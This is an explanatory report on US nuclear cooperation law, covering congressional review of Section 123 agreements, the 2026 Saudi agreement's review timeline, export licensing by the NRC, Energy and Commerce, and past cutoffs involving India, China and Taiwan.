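The President can bring an agreement that meets all nine conditions into force after 90 days unless Congress passes a law to block it. If an agreement leaves out any of the conditions, Congress must pass a law approving it before it can take effect.

The 1978 Act relied on concurrent resolutions, which do not go to the President. The Supreme Court undermined them in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had overstayed his student visa, and the immigration service decided to let him remain in the country. The House of Representatives reversed that decision on its own, using a law that allowed either chamber to do so. The Court held that a vote that changes people's legal rights is legislation, which under the Constitution must pass both chambers and go to the President for signature or veto. The House's resolution met neither requirement, and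 a concurrent resolution meets only the first. In his dissent, Justice Byron White counted nearly 200 laws with similar provisions.

In 1985 Congress switched to joint resolutions for 123 agreements but kept concurrent resolutions in other parts of the Act. For example, when the President overrules the NRC on an export license, the Act still provides for Congress to object by concurrent resolution, a method that Kerr and Nikitin call "arguably unconstitutional".

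A joint resolution needs the President's signature, and a President is unlikely to sign one that blocks his own agreement. Overriding his veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If every member votes, that means 67 senators and 290 representatives, so 34 senators or 146 representatives can prevent an override.

The deadline also makes an agreement harder to block. The Act stops an agreement if Congress adopts a resolution of disapproval "and there is enacted" such a resolution during the 60 days. A committee can use up 45 of those days by doing nothing. The Constitution gives the President ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the resolution, which is at least 11 calendar days. On a literal reading, both chambers would have about four days to pass the resolution and override a veto. Congress could still pass an ordinary law after the deadline, but without the special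 procedure, opponents could filibuster it in the Senate.

### What Congress has done with its power

Congress has never blocked a 123 agreement by enacting a resolution of disapproval. Its most forceful intervention was to attach conditions when it approved the first agreement with China, which President Reagan submitted in 1985. The joint resolution of approval barred licenses until the President had certified that China would use American supplies only for peaceful purposes and had reported on China's nonproliferation policies. Another 30 days of continuous session then had to pass.

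After the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989, Congress suspended nuclear cooperation with China and required another certification before it could resume. President Clinton signed the required certifications on January 12, 1998, and the review ended on March 18. By then, American companies had waited more than 12 years to use an agreement that Congress had formally approved. The two countries replaced that agreement in 2015. Congress could impose conditions more easily than it could block the agreement, because a President who wanted the agreement could sign the conditions into law and still hope to use the agreement later.

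Presidents have stopped or delayed agreements more often than Congress has. In September 2008, after the war in Georgia, President Bush ended the review of the Russian agreement by withdrawing his security finding. The agreement with Turkey, signed in July 2000, did not take effect until June 2008. The executive branch held it back after American agencies learned that private Turkish companies had been involved in proliferation.

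When Congress has passed separate laws on agreements, it has mostly done so to speed them up:

- **India, 2008.** President Bush submitted the agreement on September 10 and signed the law approving it on October 8, 28 days later. The normal process would not yet have finished its first period.
- **Australia, 2010.** President Obama submitted a renewal on May 5. By autumn, members worried that Congress would run out of days before it adjourned for good, and the House passed a bill on November 30 to approve the agreement anyway. The Senate did not pass its version, but the days proved sufficient, and the agreement took effect on December 22.
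- **Norway, 2016.** President Obama submitted a renewal on June 14. Congress faced the same shortage of days and approved the agreement by statute in December.

The Australian renewal took more than seven months from submission to entry into force, even though the review period is only 90 days. This is mainly because Congress doesn't count days when either chamber is adjourned for more than three days.

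### How the days count

The Act measures the review in days of "continuous session". Every calendar day counts, including weekends and days when neither chamber votes, except days when either chamber is away under an adjournment of more than three days. Kerr and Nikitin specify that the two chambers must have authorized the adjournment by concurrent resolution. A chamber can avoid such an adjournment by holding pro forma sessions every three days or so, often for a few minutes with almost nobody present. A three-week recess can therefore add three weeks to a review or nothing, depending on whether the chambers formally adjourn or hold pro forma sessions.

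If Congress adjourns *sine die* (its term for a final adjournment) at the end of its two-year term before the 90 days are complete, the count restarts from zero in the new Congress. For 123 agreements, no other adjournment resets the count, although the break between a Congress's first and second years can exclude days from it.

News reports, such as Gardner's *Trump sends Saudi nuclear deal to Congress but says Riyadh must recognize Israel* (2026), often describe the period as 90 "session days". That phrase suggests days on which Congress meets. If the Act counted only those days, a review that began in August 2026 could not have finished that year.

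### The Saudi agreement's 90 days

Sources differ on when Congress received the Saudi agreement, but the evidence for August 24 is much stronger than the evidence for July 24. The Arms Control Association (2026), which reviewed the documents, reports that the letter to the Speaker of the House is dated August 24 and that the Congressional Record noted the transmission on August 27. Gardner reported on August 25 that, according to an American official, the papers had gone to Congress the day before. The Arab Gulf States Institute (AGSI) gives the July date, two days after Trump announced the deal.

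Ninety calendar days from August 24 would have ended on November 22, but senators worked to a later deadline. The Jerusalem Post's *Vote on Trump's Saudi nuclear deal expected before December 13* reported in early October that they expected to vote by that date. The Office of Senator Jeff Merkley's *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) dates the resolution to October 15 and says that the Senate could consider it after November 29. These dates fit a count that began on September 14, probably because the weeks of the August recess did not count:

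| Date | Event | Days counted |
|---|---|---|
| August 24 | The administration sends the agreement to Congress | 0 |
| September 14 | Apparent start of the count | 0 |
| October 14 | The consultation period ends | 30 |
| October 15 | Merkley and Markey introduce their resolution | 31 |
| November 29 | The committee's 45 days run out | 76 |
| December 13 | The review ends | 90 |
| January 3, 2027 | The new Congress convenes | – |

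Without those three weeks, the review would have ended on November 22, a week before the resolution's sponsors could force a vote.

The review would end one day later for each day of a formal adjournment longer than three days, and it would take 21 such days to push the review into the next Congress. A final adjournment before December 13 would restart the count. The new Congress convenes on January 3, so a fresh review could end no earlier than about April 3, 2027, and the current resolution would have expired with the old Congress. Even with no excluded days, a count that began after October 5 would have run past the end of this Congress.

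Merkley of Oregon and Edward Markey of Massachusetts, both Democrats, object that the agreement lacks the gold standard and the Additional Protocol. They share FDD's concern about its effect on the Emirates and Iran. Markey told reporters that Saudi Arabia did not need nuclear power for electricity because it had oil, gas, wind and sun. A White House official responded to such criticism by citing Trump's statement that the deal was for civilian purposes only, and said that it would benefit American industry and workers.

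House Democrats proposed their own measure to strike down the deal in September, according to ABC News' *Democrats propose bill to strike down controversial Saudi nuclear deal* (2026). Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had told Semafor in July that he was "very concerned" about the agreement and found its timing odd. Because Republicans controlled the House until January, the measure's sponsors could not force a vote.

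Opposition extended beyond Democrats and arms control groups. AIPAC, the main pro-Israel lobbying organization, circulated a memo on September 8 urging Congress to reject the agreement, and Davenport expected resistance from members of both parties. But few Republicans had an incentive to break with the President over a resolution he could veto. In July, Semafor described the chances of passing one as dim, and on December 1 Zengerle reported that a resolution was unlikely to win majorities in both chambers.

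Merkley and Markey said that day that they expected the Senate to vote late that week or early the next. The vote still appeared to be pending on December 5, and the agreement was not yet in force. Even if the Senate passed the resolution, the sponsors would need the House to pass it too, and then two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto, all within days.

The day after his energy secretary signed the deal, Trump posted that it was "totally subject" to Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognized Israel. The agreement contains no such condition, and Saudi Arabia insists on an irreversible path to a Palestinian state before it will join. An administration official told Gardner in August that Trump's position had not changed.

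The 90-day review runs regardless of what Saudi Arabia does about Israel. When it ends, the agreement may take effect but does not do so automatically. Governments normally bring a 123 agreement into force by exchanging diplomatic notes, so Trump could withhold the American note until Saudi Arabia met his demand. He could also drop the demand, and Congress could not then reopen the review. Henry Sokolski, who heads the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, told Gardner that by submitting the agreement Trump had made it possible for the deal to proceed without Saudi recognition of Israel or a ban on enrichment.

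### What the new Congress could still do

Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, 2027. Under the 1978 rules, their majorities could have blocked any agreement still under review, and the President's consent would not have been needed. After *Chadha*, they would need Republican votes to override a veto. This is true whether the Saudi agreement is in force by then or starts a new review. A new review would still help them, because they would control the committees, the hearings and the House floor.

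Once an agreement is in force, Congress can still pass a law restricting exports under it, as it did with China. Such a law need not violate the agreement, which does not oblige the United States to sell. Getting the law past the President is harder. Congress suspended cooperation with China in a bill authorizing foreign affairs programs, and put the rule on agreements without an Additional Protocol in the defense act for 2020. Both were large bills that the President had other reasons to sign. A similar provision on Saudi Arabia could require an Additional Protocol before the NRC licenses a reactor, or bar the transfer of enrichment technology. Trump might accept the first if the rest of the bill mattered enough to him, but the second would deny the Saudis technology they have sought for years.

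Sokolski and Sharon Squassoni, a former government nonproliferation specialist now at George Washington University, argued in The National Interest in November that the new Congress should attach conditions to the deal. Robert Einhorn of the Brookings Institution, a former State Department official, had argued in October for approving it while reducing its risks. All three consider the agreement likely to survive.

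Some members want to change the default so that an agreement takes effect only if Congress approves it. S. 4243, a Senate bill from March 2026, would apply that rule to an agreement with Saudi Arabia and also calls for the country to renounce enrichment and reprocessing. H.R. 547, a 2009 House bill, would have required congressional approval of nuclear cooperation agreements generally.

Supporters of requiring Congress to approve each agreement can argue that the rule would make an administration bargain with Congress before it signs. The usual objection is that a crowded calendar or a few determined senators could then stop an agreement that meets every legal condition. The calendar is a weak objection for partners that nobody opposes, since Congress approved Norway's renewal by statute in the last weeks of a session. It is a stronger objection for controversial partners, though those are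 the cases in which supporters want a vote. Drafters of bills that would give Congress a say over AI chip exports must also choose whether to require its approval.

AGSI lists oversight and budgeting as the new Congress's other means of influence, and Congress can begin both without the President's agreement. Committee chairs could hold the hearings that the current Congress skipped and demand the two confidential side letters. One letter reportedly covers the preference for American suppliers, and the Arms Control Association thinks the letters probably also contain terms on enrichment. Appropriators could refuse to fund the joint study on which Saudi enrichment depends, although the President would have to sign any spending bill that withheld the money.

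The timing makes these tools more useful than they would be for an agreement to sell only reactors. If the agreement takes effect in December 2026 and the two-year study begins at once, the study will finish in late 2028, within the term of the Congress that convenes in January 2027. Members of that Congress could therefore question officials about the study while it is under way, before either government has committed to building an enrichment plant.

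## Export licenses after an agreement takes effect

A 123 agreement makes exports possible, but each export still needs its own approval. An American company that wanted to sell a one-gigawatt reactor to a new partner would usually go to the Energy Department first, because it cannot bid without showing the buyer technical information. It would then need licenses from the NRC and perhaps the Commerce Department to ship equipment. Years later, the partner would need another kind of approval to reprocess the fuel.

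| Approval | What it covers | Who decides | Needs a 123 agreement? | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC license (Part 110) | The reactor, its major components and fuel | The NRC, after the State Department sends the executive branch's judgment | Yes, except for some components | Applications, decisions and dissents |
| Part 810 authorization | Designs, training and operating know-how | The Secretary of Energy, if the State Department concurs | No | The list of approved destinations, but not always individual authorizations |
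| Commerce license | Dual-use equipment | BIS, with the State, Defense and Energy Departments | No | Very little |
| Subsequent arrangement | Later approvals, such as reprocessing | The Secretary of Energy, if the State Department concurs | Yes | A Federal Register notice |

### The NRC license for the reactor and its fuel

Part 110 is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulation on nuclear exports and imports. Its list of controlled equipment follows the lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and the commission has revised the regulation as those lists changed (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2021). American companies' main competitors are in countries that also belong to the group, so they face controls on much the same equipment.

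When a company applies for an export license, the State Department collects the views of the Energy, Defense and Commerce Departments. Under the U.S. Code's *Export licensing procedures*, the executive branch has 60 days to judge whether the export would harm American security. The Secretary of State can allow more time if that is in the national interest but must notify the foreign affairs committees in Congress. The Secretary must also report how well the partner country has kept to its agreement.

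The NRC then applies the six criteria in Section 127, which cover safeguards, nuclear explosives, physical security, transfers to other countries, reprocessing and copied technology. These are somewhat looser than the nine conditions because they do not include a right of return or approved storage sites, and they rule out explosives but not other military uses, such as submarine fuel. Section 128 also requires a non-nuclear-weapon state to have comprehensive safeguards "at the time of the export".

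The partner has already promised most of this in its agreement, but the second check matters because the safeguards and explosives criteria also cover earlier American exports. A partner that kept inspectors away from its first reactor would fail the safeguards criterion when it applied for fuel for its second.

The NRC does this check largely on paper. It can accept the partner's assurances and other information the government holds, and does not have to visit the country. It holds a public hearing only if it decides that a hearing would serve the public interest and help it reach a decision. In 1981 a federal appeals court upheld the NRC's license to export an American reactor to the Philippines, which opponents had challenged over dangers at the site. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1981), Judge Wilkey concluded that the NRC did not have to study those local dangers and could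 defer to the executive branch on whether the export was inimical. No other judge joined his opinion, so it is weak authority, but it describes fairly well how the NRC and the executive branch usually divide the work.

Congress has added other restrictions since 1978. Kerr and Nikitin describe a 2010 law that bars licenses for a country if the United States has sanctioned one of its companies or other entities for certain nuclear dealings with Iran, though the President can waive the ban. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 requires the NRC to notify Congress when it licenses certain exports to a country without an Additional Protocol. That rule would apply to Saudi Arabia, but only to exports of uranium enriched to 20 percent or more, reactors that use it, and reprocessing equipment. A license for ordinary reactor fuel or an enrichment plant would not require notice.

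### When the President overrides the NRC

The NRC begins its review while the State Department is still working. If the NRC has not decided within 60 days of receiving the executive branch's judgment, it must explain the delay to the company in writing. After another 60 days without a decision, the President may authorize the export, unless the NRC has opened public proceedings or sent the executive branch further questions. If the State Department uses its full 60 days, the President could authorize the export about six months after the company applied. His authorization is subject to the same rules as when he overrules an outright refusal, including 60 days for Congress to object.

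President Carter used this power for India in April, within seven weeks of signing the 1978 Act. The NRC had split 2 to 2 on a shipment of reactor fuel, so it could not approve the license. In June 1980 he issued a second order, which covered two applications for nuclear material and five for components (notes in the U.S. Code reprint both orders). By then the NRC had voted unanimously against the fuel because India would not accept safeguards on all its plants. The House voted 298 to 98 to block the exports, but the Senate voted 48 to 46 to allow them, and under the rules of the time, blocking them required both chambers to object. The NRC's refusal did not stop the shipments, but it forced Carter to defend them in public and put the matter to a vote in Congress.

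Overrides can also become routine. The European countries in Euratom had not agreed to the American terms on transfers and reprocessing when the 1978 Act took effect. Presidents issued 16 executive orders between 1980 and 1995 to keep trade with them going, usually for a year at a time.

Section 128 has a separate waiver, also subject to review by Congress. If Congress does not block the first license for a country, the comprehensive safeguards test no longer applies to that country. The President must still send Congress the first license issued after each further 12 months, so Congress can review the exception about once a year while the trade continues.

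In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its rules. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* scheduled a final rule on Part 110, the export licensing regulation, for June 2026. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) later put the date at August 27. Neither schedule includes a proposed rule for public comment. The NRC can change its own procedures, but only Congress can change the tests in Sections 127 and 128.

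### Energy Department permission for know-how

Part 810 covers what the company tells or teaches the buyer. Sending reactor drawings abroad counts as an export, and so can showing them to a foreign engineer in an American office. Some activities have general authorization, so the company can go ahead without asking and report afterward. For others, the company must apply for specific authorization, and the Secretary of Energy must find that the activity would not be "inimical to the interest of the United States". The Secretary must first consult the NRC, the Commerce and Defense Departments, and, for transfers to China or Russia, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

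For ordinary reactor technology, the destination usually determines whether an export needs general or specific authorization. The Energy Department once listed the countries that needed specific authorization. The law firm Steptoe's *Department of Energy Issues Final Rule* explains that the department replaced that list with one of generally authorized countries. As a result, exports to a country the department has not considered now need specific authorization. Enrichment and reprocessing technology needs specific authorization for every destination.

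The Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2025) added the Philippines and Singapore to the list in November 2025. Energy Secretary Chris Wright approved Thailand in April 2026, bringing the total to 51 destinations, according to the Department of Energy (2026). The Secretary's decision came about nine months after the 123 agreement took effect for Singapore and Thailand, and 14 months after for the Philippines. During that time, companies still had to apply for specific authorization to share reactor designs there.

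Saudi Arabia would probably face a similar wait if its agreement takes effect. Until the Secretary adds the country to the list, companies will need specific authorization for reactor technology, as they have for years. They would need it for enrichment technology even after the country is listed.

### The Saudi authorizations disclosed in 2019

In March 2019 Reuters reported that Energy Secretary Rick Perry had approved six authorizations for companies to share nuclear power technology with Saudi Arabia. The United States had no 123 agreement with Saudi Arabia and was not close to one, but Part 810 authorizations do not require one. The approvals let companies do preliminary work, such as preparing bids.

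The dispute was mostly over secrecy. The department had previously let the public read Part 810 authorizations at its headquarters. This time it withheld them, saying each company had asked it to. Perry told senators that the companies wanted to protect proprietary information. In June, Senator Tim Kaine of Virginia, who had pressed for the dates, announced that the department had approved two transfers after Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, a Virginia resident. It approved one on October 18, 2018, 16 days after the killing, and the other in February 2019.

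Companies can have good reasons to keep a design or a bid confidential, but that does not explain why the department withheld the dates or the number of approvals for each country. A competitor would learn little from either. Congress was then arguing over the terms of a Saudi agreement, and it learned from a news report that cooperation had already started. The department could publish the country, the date and the general type of technology for every specific authorization and still keep the technical details private.

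### Later approvals under an agreement

After the reactor starts up, the partner may want to send spent fuel abroad, reprocess it or move plutonium. These requests lead to subsequent arrangements under Section 131 of the Atomic Energy Act. Before approving one, the Secretary of Energy must consult the NRC and the Defense Department and publish a notice in the Federal Register with a written finding that the arrangement will not be inimical to American security. The Secretary must then wait at least 15 days.

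The U.S. Code's *Subsequent arrangements* requires extra review for some requests. If the State, Energy or Defense Secretary or the NRC thinks an arrangement "might significantly contribute to proliferation", the State Department must write a proliferation assessment, normally within 60 days. For transfers of more than 2 kilograms of plutonium or 5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, roughly the Category I thresholds, the Energy Secretary must ask the Defense Secretary whether the protection against theft is adequate. Before approving reprocessing, or the transfer of more than 500 grams of the resulting plutonium, the government must report to the foreign affairs committees and wait 15 days of continuous session. Section 131 gives Congress no fast procedure for blocking these approvals, so opponents would have to pass an ordinary law in about two weeks.

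Reprocessing at newer plants must also pass the timely-warning test, in which the State and Energy Secretaries weigh the added proliferation risk and, above all, how early the United States would learn of a diversion. For plants that were already reprocessing power reactor fuel in March 1978, the Energy Secretary need only "attempt to ensure" comparable conditions.

Read strictly, the timely-warning test would rule out most reprocessing, because a country could turn separated plutonium into bomb parts in less than the month inspectors aim to detect its loss within. But under the law, timely warning is only the foremost of several factors, so the secretaries can approve a request if the partner's record and alliances reassure them. They must also judge how much approval would raise the risk above its level at the time of the request, which gives a country that already holds tons of plutonium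 an easier case than a newcomer. The United States probably could not have given Japan advance consent under the strict reading.

Subsequent arrangements can also add controls. The 2010 arrangement with India sets out how American officials can inspect physical protection at its two new reprocessing plants, a right that GAO did not find in the agreements themselves.

### Dual-use equipment

The 1978 Act also required controls on goods that the NRC does not license but that could help someone build a bomb. The Secretary of Commerce got this job the same year, according to a note in the U.S. Code. The Commerce Department's list includes high-strength aluminum, vacuum pumps, precision machine tools and some equipment for the non-nuclear part of a power plant, such as turbine generators. In the reactor sale, the same company might need an NRC license for the coolant pumps and a Commerce license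 for the generator. Commerce can also require a license for an unlisted item if the exporter knows the buyer will use it in nuclear explosives or in nuclear work outside safeguards.

These controls matter most for goods with innocent uses. Triggered spark gaps are high-speed switches that hospitals use in machines that break up kidney stones, but they can also set off a nuclear weapon. In 2003 Asher Karni, a businessman in South Africa, ordered 200 of them, supposedly for a hospital. The order was suspicious because no hospital needs that many. American agents, acting on a tip, had the manufacturer disable the switches before shipping them, and Karni sent the first shipment on to Pakistan.

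BIS reviews these applications with other departments, under the same process it uses for AI chips. The rules call for a decision or a referral to the President within 90 days, not counting time officials spend waiting for some kinds of information.

### Industry's complaint of delay

American nuclear companies complain mostly about Part 810. The Nuclear Energy Institute, their trade association, has argued for years that a specific authorization can take a year or more, while foreign competitors get permission faster. A company can lose a sale because of the delay, since a buyer comparing bids will not wait for one bidder's drawings. An NRC license usually delays a project less, because the company can apply for it while the partner prepares the site.

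President Trump's executive order *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025) directed the Energy Secretary to decide Part 810 requests within 30 days. The 30 days begin only after the department has a complete application and has finished its own analysis, and they exclude time spent waiting for the State Department's concurrence or the foreign government's assurances, so a request could take a year and still meet the limit. The order also directed the State Department to look for other burdens on nuclear exports, and the Energy Department has since automated more of its online application system.

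The argument for having several agencies review a license is that they know different things. The Energy Department's laboratories understand weapons, the State Department knows the buyer's government, and BIS may have seen the same buyer ordering suspicious equipment. The NRC also does not promote reactor sales or conduct diplomacy, which made its vote on India harder to dismiss. But separate reviews help only if the agencies share what they learn, and they have not always done so, as the NRC found with the Russian agreement in 2008.

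The government could eliminate much of the delay without removing a reviewer. The 1978 Act already lets the NRC cover several similar exports to one country with a single finding, or rely on its last finding if nothing important has changed. Domenici's amendment that year would have gone further. The Energy Department could use the same approach for repeat Part 810 requests, and it could ask partners for standing assurances during 123 negotiations instead of waiting for a new letter with each application. It could also decide whether to add a country to the general list while Congress reviews that country's agreement. For Thailand, that might have spared companies up to nine months of applying for specific authorization.

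## Suspending cooperation and demanding exports back

If a partner breaks its promises, the United States can refuse its next export license. More broadly, Section 129 of the Atomic Energy Act ends nuclear exports to a country once the President finds that it has done certain things, such as testing a bomb. The government can also suspend cooperation for other reasons, under the agreement's own terms or a law passed by Congress. The right of return in condition 4 lets the United States demand back what it has already supplied. Washington has stopped nuclear trade with partners more than once, but there appears to be no public record of it formally invoking the right of return.

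### Conduct that ends exports

Exports to a non-nuclear-weapon state must stop if the President finds that, since March 10, 1978, it has:

- exploded a nuclear device;
- terminated or abrogated IAEA safeguards;
- materially violated a safeguards agreement; or
- used nuclear material in work of "direct significance" for making or acquiring a bomb, without enough progress toward stopping.

Exports to any country, including a nuclear-weapon state, must stop if the President finds that it has:

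- materially violated its agreement with the United States, or the terms of other American supplies;
- helped or encouraged a non-nuclear-weapon state to do such weapons work, without enough progress toward stopping; or
- agreed to transfer reprocessing technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state's control, outside an international arrangement that the United States supports.

Only the President can make these findings, and the text in the U.S. Code sets no deadline. A nuclear explosion would be hard to ignore, since earthquake sensors around the world would probably detect it. The other triggers give him more discretion, because he decides which violations are "material" and whether a country has made "sufficient progress" toward ending its weapons work.

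Even after a finding, the President can let exports continue if he determines that stopping them would seriously harm nonproliferation aims or endanger American security. He must send Congress his reasons and wait 60 days of continuous session. Congress could originally block this waiver with a concurrent resolution. Since 2008 it has needed a joint resolution, which the President can veto, just as he can veto a resolution to block an agreement.

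A 2005 amendment bans nuclear exports to governments that the Secretary of State has identified as sponsors of terrorism, whatever their nuclear record. The ban is wider than the original cutoff, expressly including know-how under Part 810 and nuclear-related goods on the Commerce Department's list, though it exempts safety and monitoring equipment such as radiation detectors and seals. To waive it, the President must certify, among other things, that the waiver will not make the country more likely to acquire nuclear weapons or reactors. That seems to rule out a waiver for selling a reactor.

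### Ending cooperation under an agreement's own terms

The 2008 agreement with India lets either government terminate it for any reason on a year's written notice. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, the government seeking termination may stop cooperating during that year if consultations do not settle the dispute. The two governments must consider whether a "changed security environment" or another country's actions led to the problem. India could therefore argue that a nuclear test in response to a Pakistani one should not end cooperation, but the United States would not have to agree.

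The US-India agreement does not mention nuclear tests, and the two governments described the consequences of a test differently. The State Department answered congressional questions about this in early 2008, but at its request the answers were kept private until September. *Nonproliferation Experts Analyze State Department Responses to Congressional Questions* (Squassoni, McGoldrick and Kimball, 2008) reported that the department claimed a right to give notice and stop all cooperation at once, whereas Indian officials had described a year's cooling-off period. *Minding the Gaps* (Squassoni, 2008) urged the Nuclear Suppliers Group to rule out further supplies to India after any test. In September 2008 the group exempted India from its rules without requiring an automatic cutoff of supplies after a test.

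The Hyde Act lifted Section 129's cutoff of American exports for India's 1998 nuclear test and its continuing weapons work, but not for a future test. If India tested again, the President would have to end exports or justify a waiver to Congress.

India tried to reduce the damage a cutoff could do. In the agreement, the United States promised to support a strategic fuel reserve to guard against supply disruptions over the lifetime of India's reactors. India took this to allow a reserve large enough to last that long, but the State Department suggested the United States might not supply so much. A spokesperson for the governing Congress Party said in September 2008 that such reserves would keep the reactors running even if other countries ended cooperation after a nuclear test. The State Department had already told Congress that the fuel assurances were not meant to protect India from the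 consequences of testing. So far the dispute has had little practical effect, because no American company has sold India a reactor since the agreement took effect, according to the Arms Control Association.

### What the United States could ask to have back

The right of return applies once a non-nuclear-weapon state has exploded a nuclear device or abandoned a safeguards agreement, and it also covers special nuclear material made with American supplies. India's agreement extends the right to components and non-nuclear material, such as heavy water. In July 2007 reporters asked Nicholas Burns, the American diplomat who had led the negotiations, about a possible repeat of an earlier dispute over Indian reactor fuel. He answered that "American law insists that the right of return be preserved" (Krishnaswami 2007).

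Under the India agreement, the United States must send any demand for the return of its exports on or before the date the agreement ends. If it terminates the agreement without making the demand, it loses the right to do so.

The Atomic Energy Act does not specify who pays when the United States demands its exports back. The India agreement requires the government demanding the return to pay the items' fair market value and the costs of removal before taking them. If India tested a nuclear weapon and the United States demanded the return of a working power reactor, it could owe India billions of dollars.

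A reactor is also nearly impossible to move. Its steel pressure vessel weighs several hundred tons and becomes radioactive in use, and workers would have to cut the plant apart to extract it. After 20 years, a one-gigawatt reactor would have discharged about 400 tons of spent fuel, or 40 loads at ten tons of fuel per shipping cask. Each loaded cask weighs more than 100 tons. The United States has no permanent repository for the waste, and Kerr and Nikitin note that Congress has special procedures for reviewing plans to store foreign spent fuel on American soil. The partner would lose the reactor's electricity, and its government, having just broken with Washington, would have to cooperate in the removal.

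Smaller items are easier to recover. Fresh fuel is only mildly radioactive, and a reactor that stops receiving it must shut down within a couple of years. The State Department told Congress that it could ask India to return fresh fuel. Separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the materials that matter most for a bomb, can also be moved, as can heavy water.

An enrichment plant would be a harder case. The Arms Control Association warns that Saudi Arabia could seize or nationalize an American-built plant if relations collapsed. Seizure alone would not meet either statutory trigger for the right of return, so Washington would need a wider clause in the agreement. Centrifuges are easier to move than a reactor, and therefore easier to hide.

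### Tarapur and the limits of a cutoff

Burns's questioners had in mind a dispute over two American-built reactors at Tarapur, near Bombay. Under a 1963 agreement, the United States was to supply their fuel for 30 years. India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, told the Lok Sabha (1981), the lower house of parliament, that India had promised in return to use only American enriched uranium there until 1993. The 1978 Act put the American supply at risk because Section 128 required comprehensive safeguards, which India refused to accept.

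President Carter kept some fuel flowing by overruling the NRC. Rao told the Rajya Sabha (1982), India's upper house, that the Reagan administration proposed in July 1982 that France take over the supply. This let Washington avoid both granting India an exception and leaving the reactors without fuel, but it did not settle who controlled the spent fuel. *Making A Mess* (Girilal Jain Archive), an Indian editorial of the time, criticized New Delhi for signing the French deal without settling that question. According to the editorial, the Americans had always insisted that India would gain no right to reprocess the spent fuel even if they failed to supply fuel.

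India claimed that it would be free to use the plutonium for anything, including weapons, once the agreement expired in 1993. The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur* (1984), a legal brief from an American nonproliferation group, argued that this claim was already a breach. It proposed that Washington have France suspend fuel deliveries and, if India still gave no assurances, end the agreement and demand early repayment of American aid loans. It urged quick action because the threat to withhold fuel would end in 1993.

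The United States did not follow that advice. After the agreement expired, the United States neither removed the spent fuel nor accepted India's claim to it, according to the India Environment Portal's *US lifts embargo*. India agreed to new IAEA safeguards on the site in 1994 and later bought fuel from China and Russia. The American cutoff caused India some delay and made it look for other suppliers, but India still refused to open all its nuclear plants to inspectors, and it tested nuclear weapons again in 1998.

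### China after Tiananmen

Section 129 does not cover a government that kills protesters, so Congress suspended nuclear cooperation with China by statute after the Tiananmen Square crackdown in June 1989. The law set political conditions, which the President could waive in the national interest, and required him to certify China's assurances that it was not helping other countries acquire nuclear weapons. Kerr and Nikitin record that President Clinton issued a waiver, a report and a certification in January 1998.

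The suspension blocked trade that had not yet begun, because the conditions Congress had attached to the agreement in 1985 were still unmet. China had no American power reactors to lose. It bought plants from France, Canada and Russia instead, and American companies bore much of the cost. But the suspension gave Washington something to offer. While China still wanted access to American reactors, it promised in 1996 not to help nuclear facilities outside safeguards, and in 1997 to start no new nuclear projects with Iran. It is unclear how much the suspension contributed to these promises, since the two governments were also bargaining over other matters.

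### Taiwan's reactor

Taiwan is the closest case to a recall. Its 40-megawatt research reactor was the same Canadian model as the one that supplied plutonium for India's 1974 test, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*. In the 1970s IAEA inspectors uncovered secret work on plutonium in Taiwan. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* (1997) reports that Washington then demanded that Taiwan dismantle its plutonium facilities and return a small amount of separated plutonium that the United States had supplied for experiments. The institute does not link the demand for the plutonium to a right-of-return clause, and condition 4 did not become law until 1978.

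The United States could not recall the reactor because Canada had supplied it, so Washington negotiated for the spent fuel instead. The State Department's *Chronology of TRR Conversion/Spent Fuel Return Program* records that in April 1978 Taiwan agreed to pay for transporting 470 fuel elements to the United States. In June 1982 they agreed to move all the spent fuel, but the reactor kept running. *Taiwan Research Reactor (TRR) Spent Fuel*, an internal State Department memo (Negroponte 1986), reported that the reactor discharged 180 rods a year and that about 2,000 were in storage. At that rate, it had discharged nearly 700 more rods since the 1982 agreement.

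In January 1988 the CIA brought Chang Hsien-yi, a colonel and nuclear scientist who had been its informant, to the United States. Taiwan's president, Chiang Ching-kuo, died the same month. The Reagan administration used Chang's evidence to press the new president, Lee Teng-hui, to end the program, and then sent specialists to Taiwan, according to ABC 17 News. By March, Taiwan had stopped building a secret plutonium plant and shut down the reactor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). The National Archives' *ISCAP Decisions Table 2014* (2014) lists State Department papers from 1988 on a second phase of fuel shipments and on transferring the reactor's heavy water to the United States.

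Taiwan yielded mainly because it depended on the United States for protection against China. It also ran six American-built power reactors. The National Security Archive contrasts Taiwan with India and Pakistan, over which Washington had far less influence. Even so, despite the pressure of the 1970s and its own promises, Taiwan revived the plutonium work a decade later, and Washington relied on an informant to prove it.

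### Promises that outlive the agreement

A cutoff under Section 129 stops exports but does not cancel the partner's promises. If the agreement ends, the safeguards on American supplies under condition 1 continue, while the wider safeguards under condition 2 are tied to continued trade. The India agreement also keeps its clauses on peaceful use, physical protection, storage, transfers and reprocessing in force while the items they cover remain in the country. These clauses address the problem at Tarapur, where India could argue that its obligations had an end date.

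India, however, insists on a right to take "corrective measures" if foreign fuel supplies fail. Squassoni, McGoldrick and Kimball read this as implying that India's duty to keep its own reactors under safeguards depends on the fuel supply.

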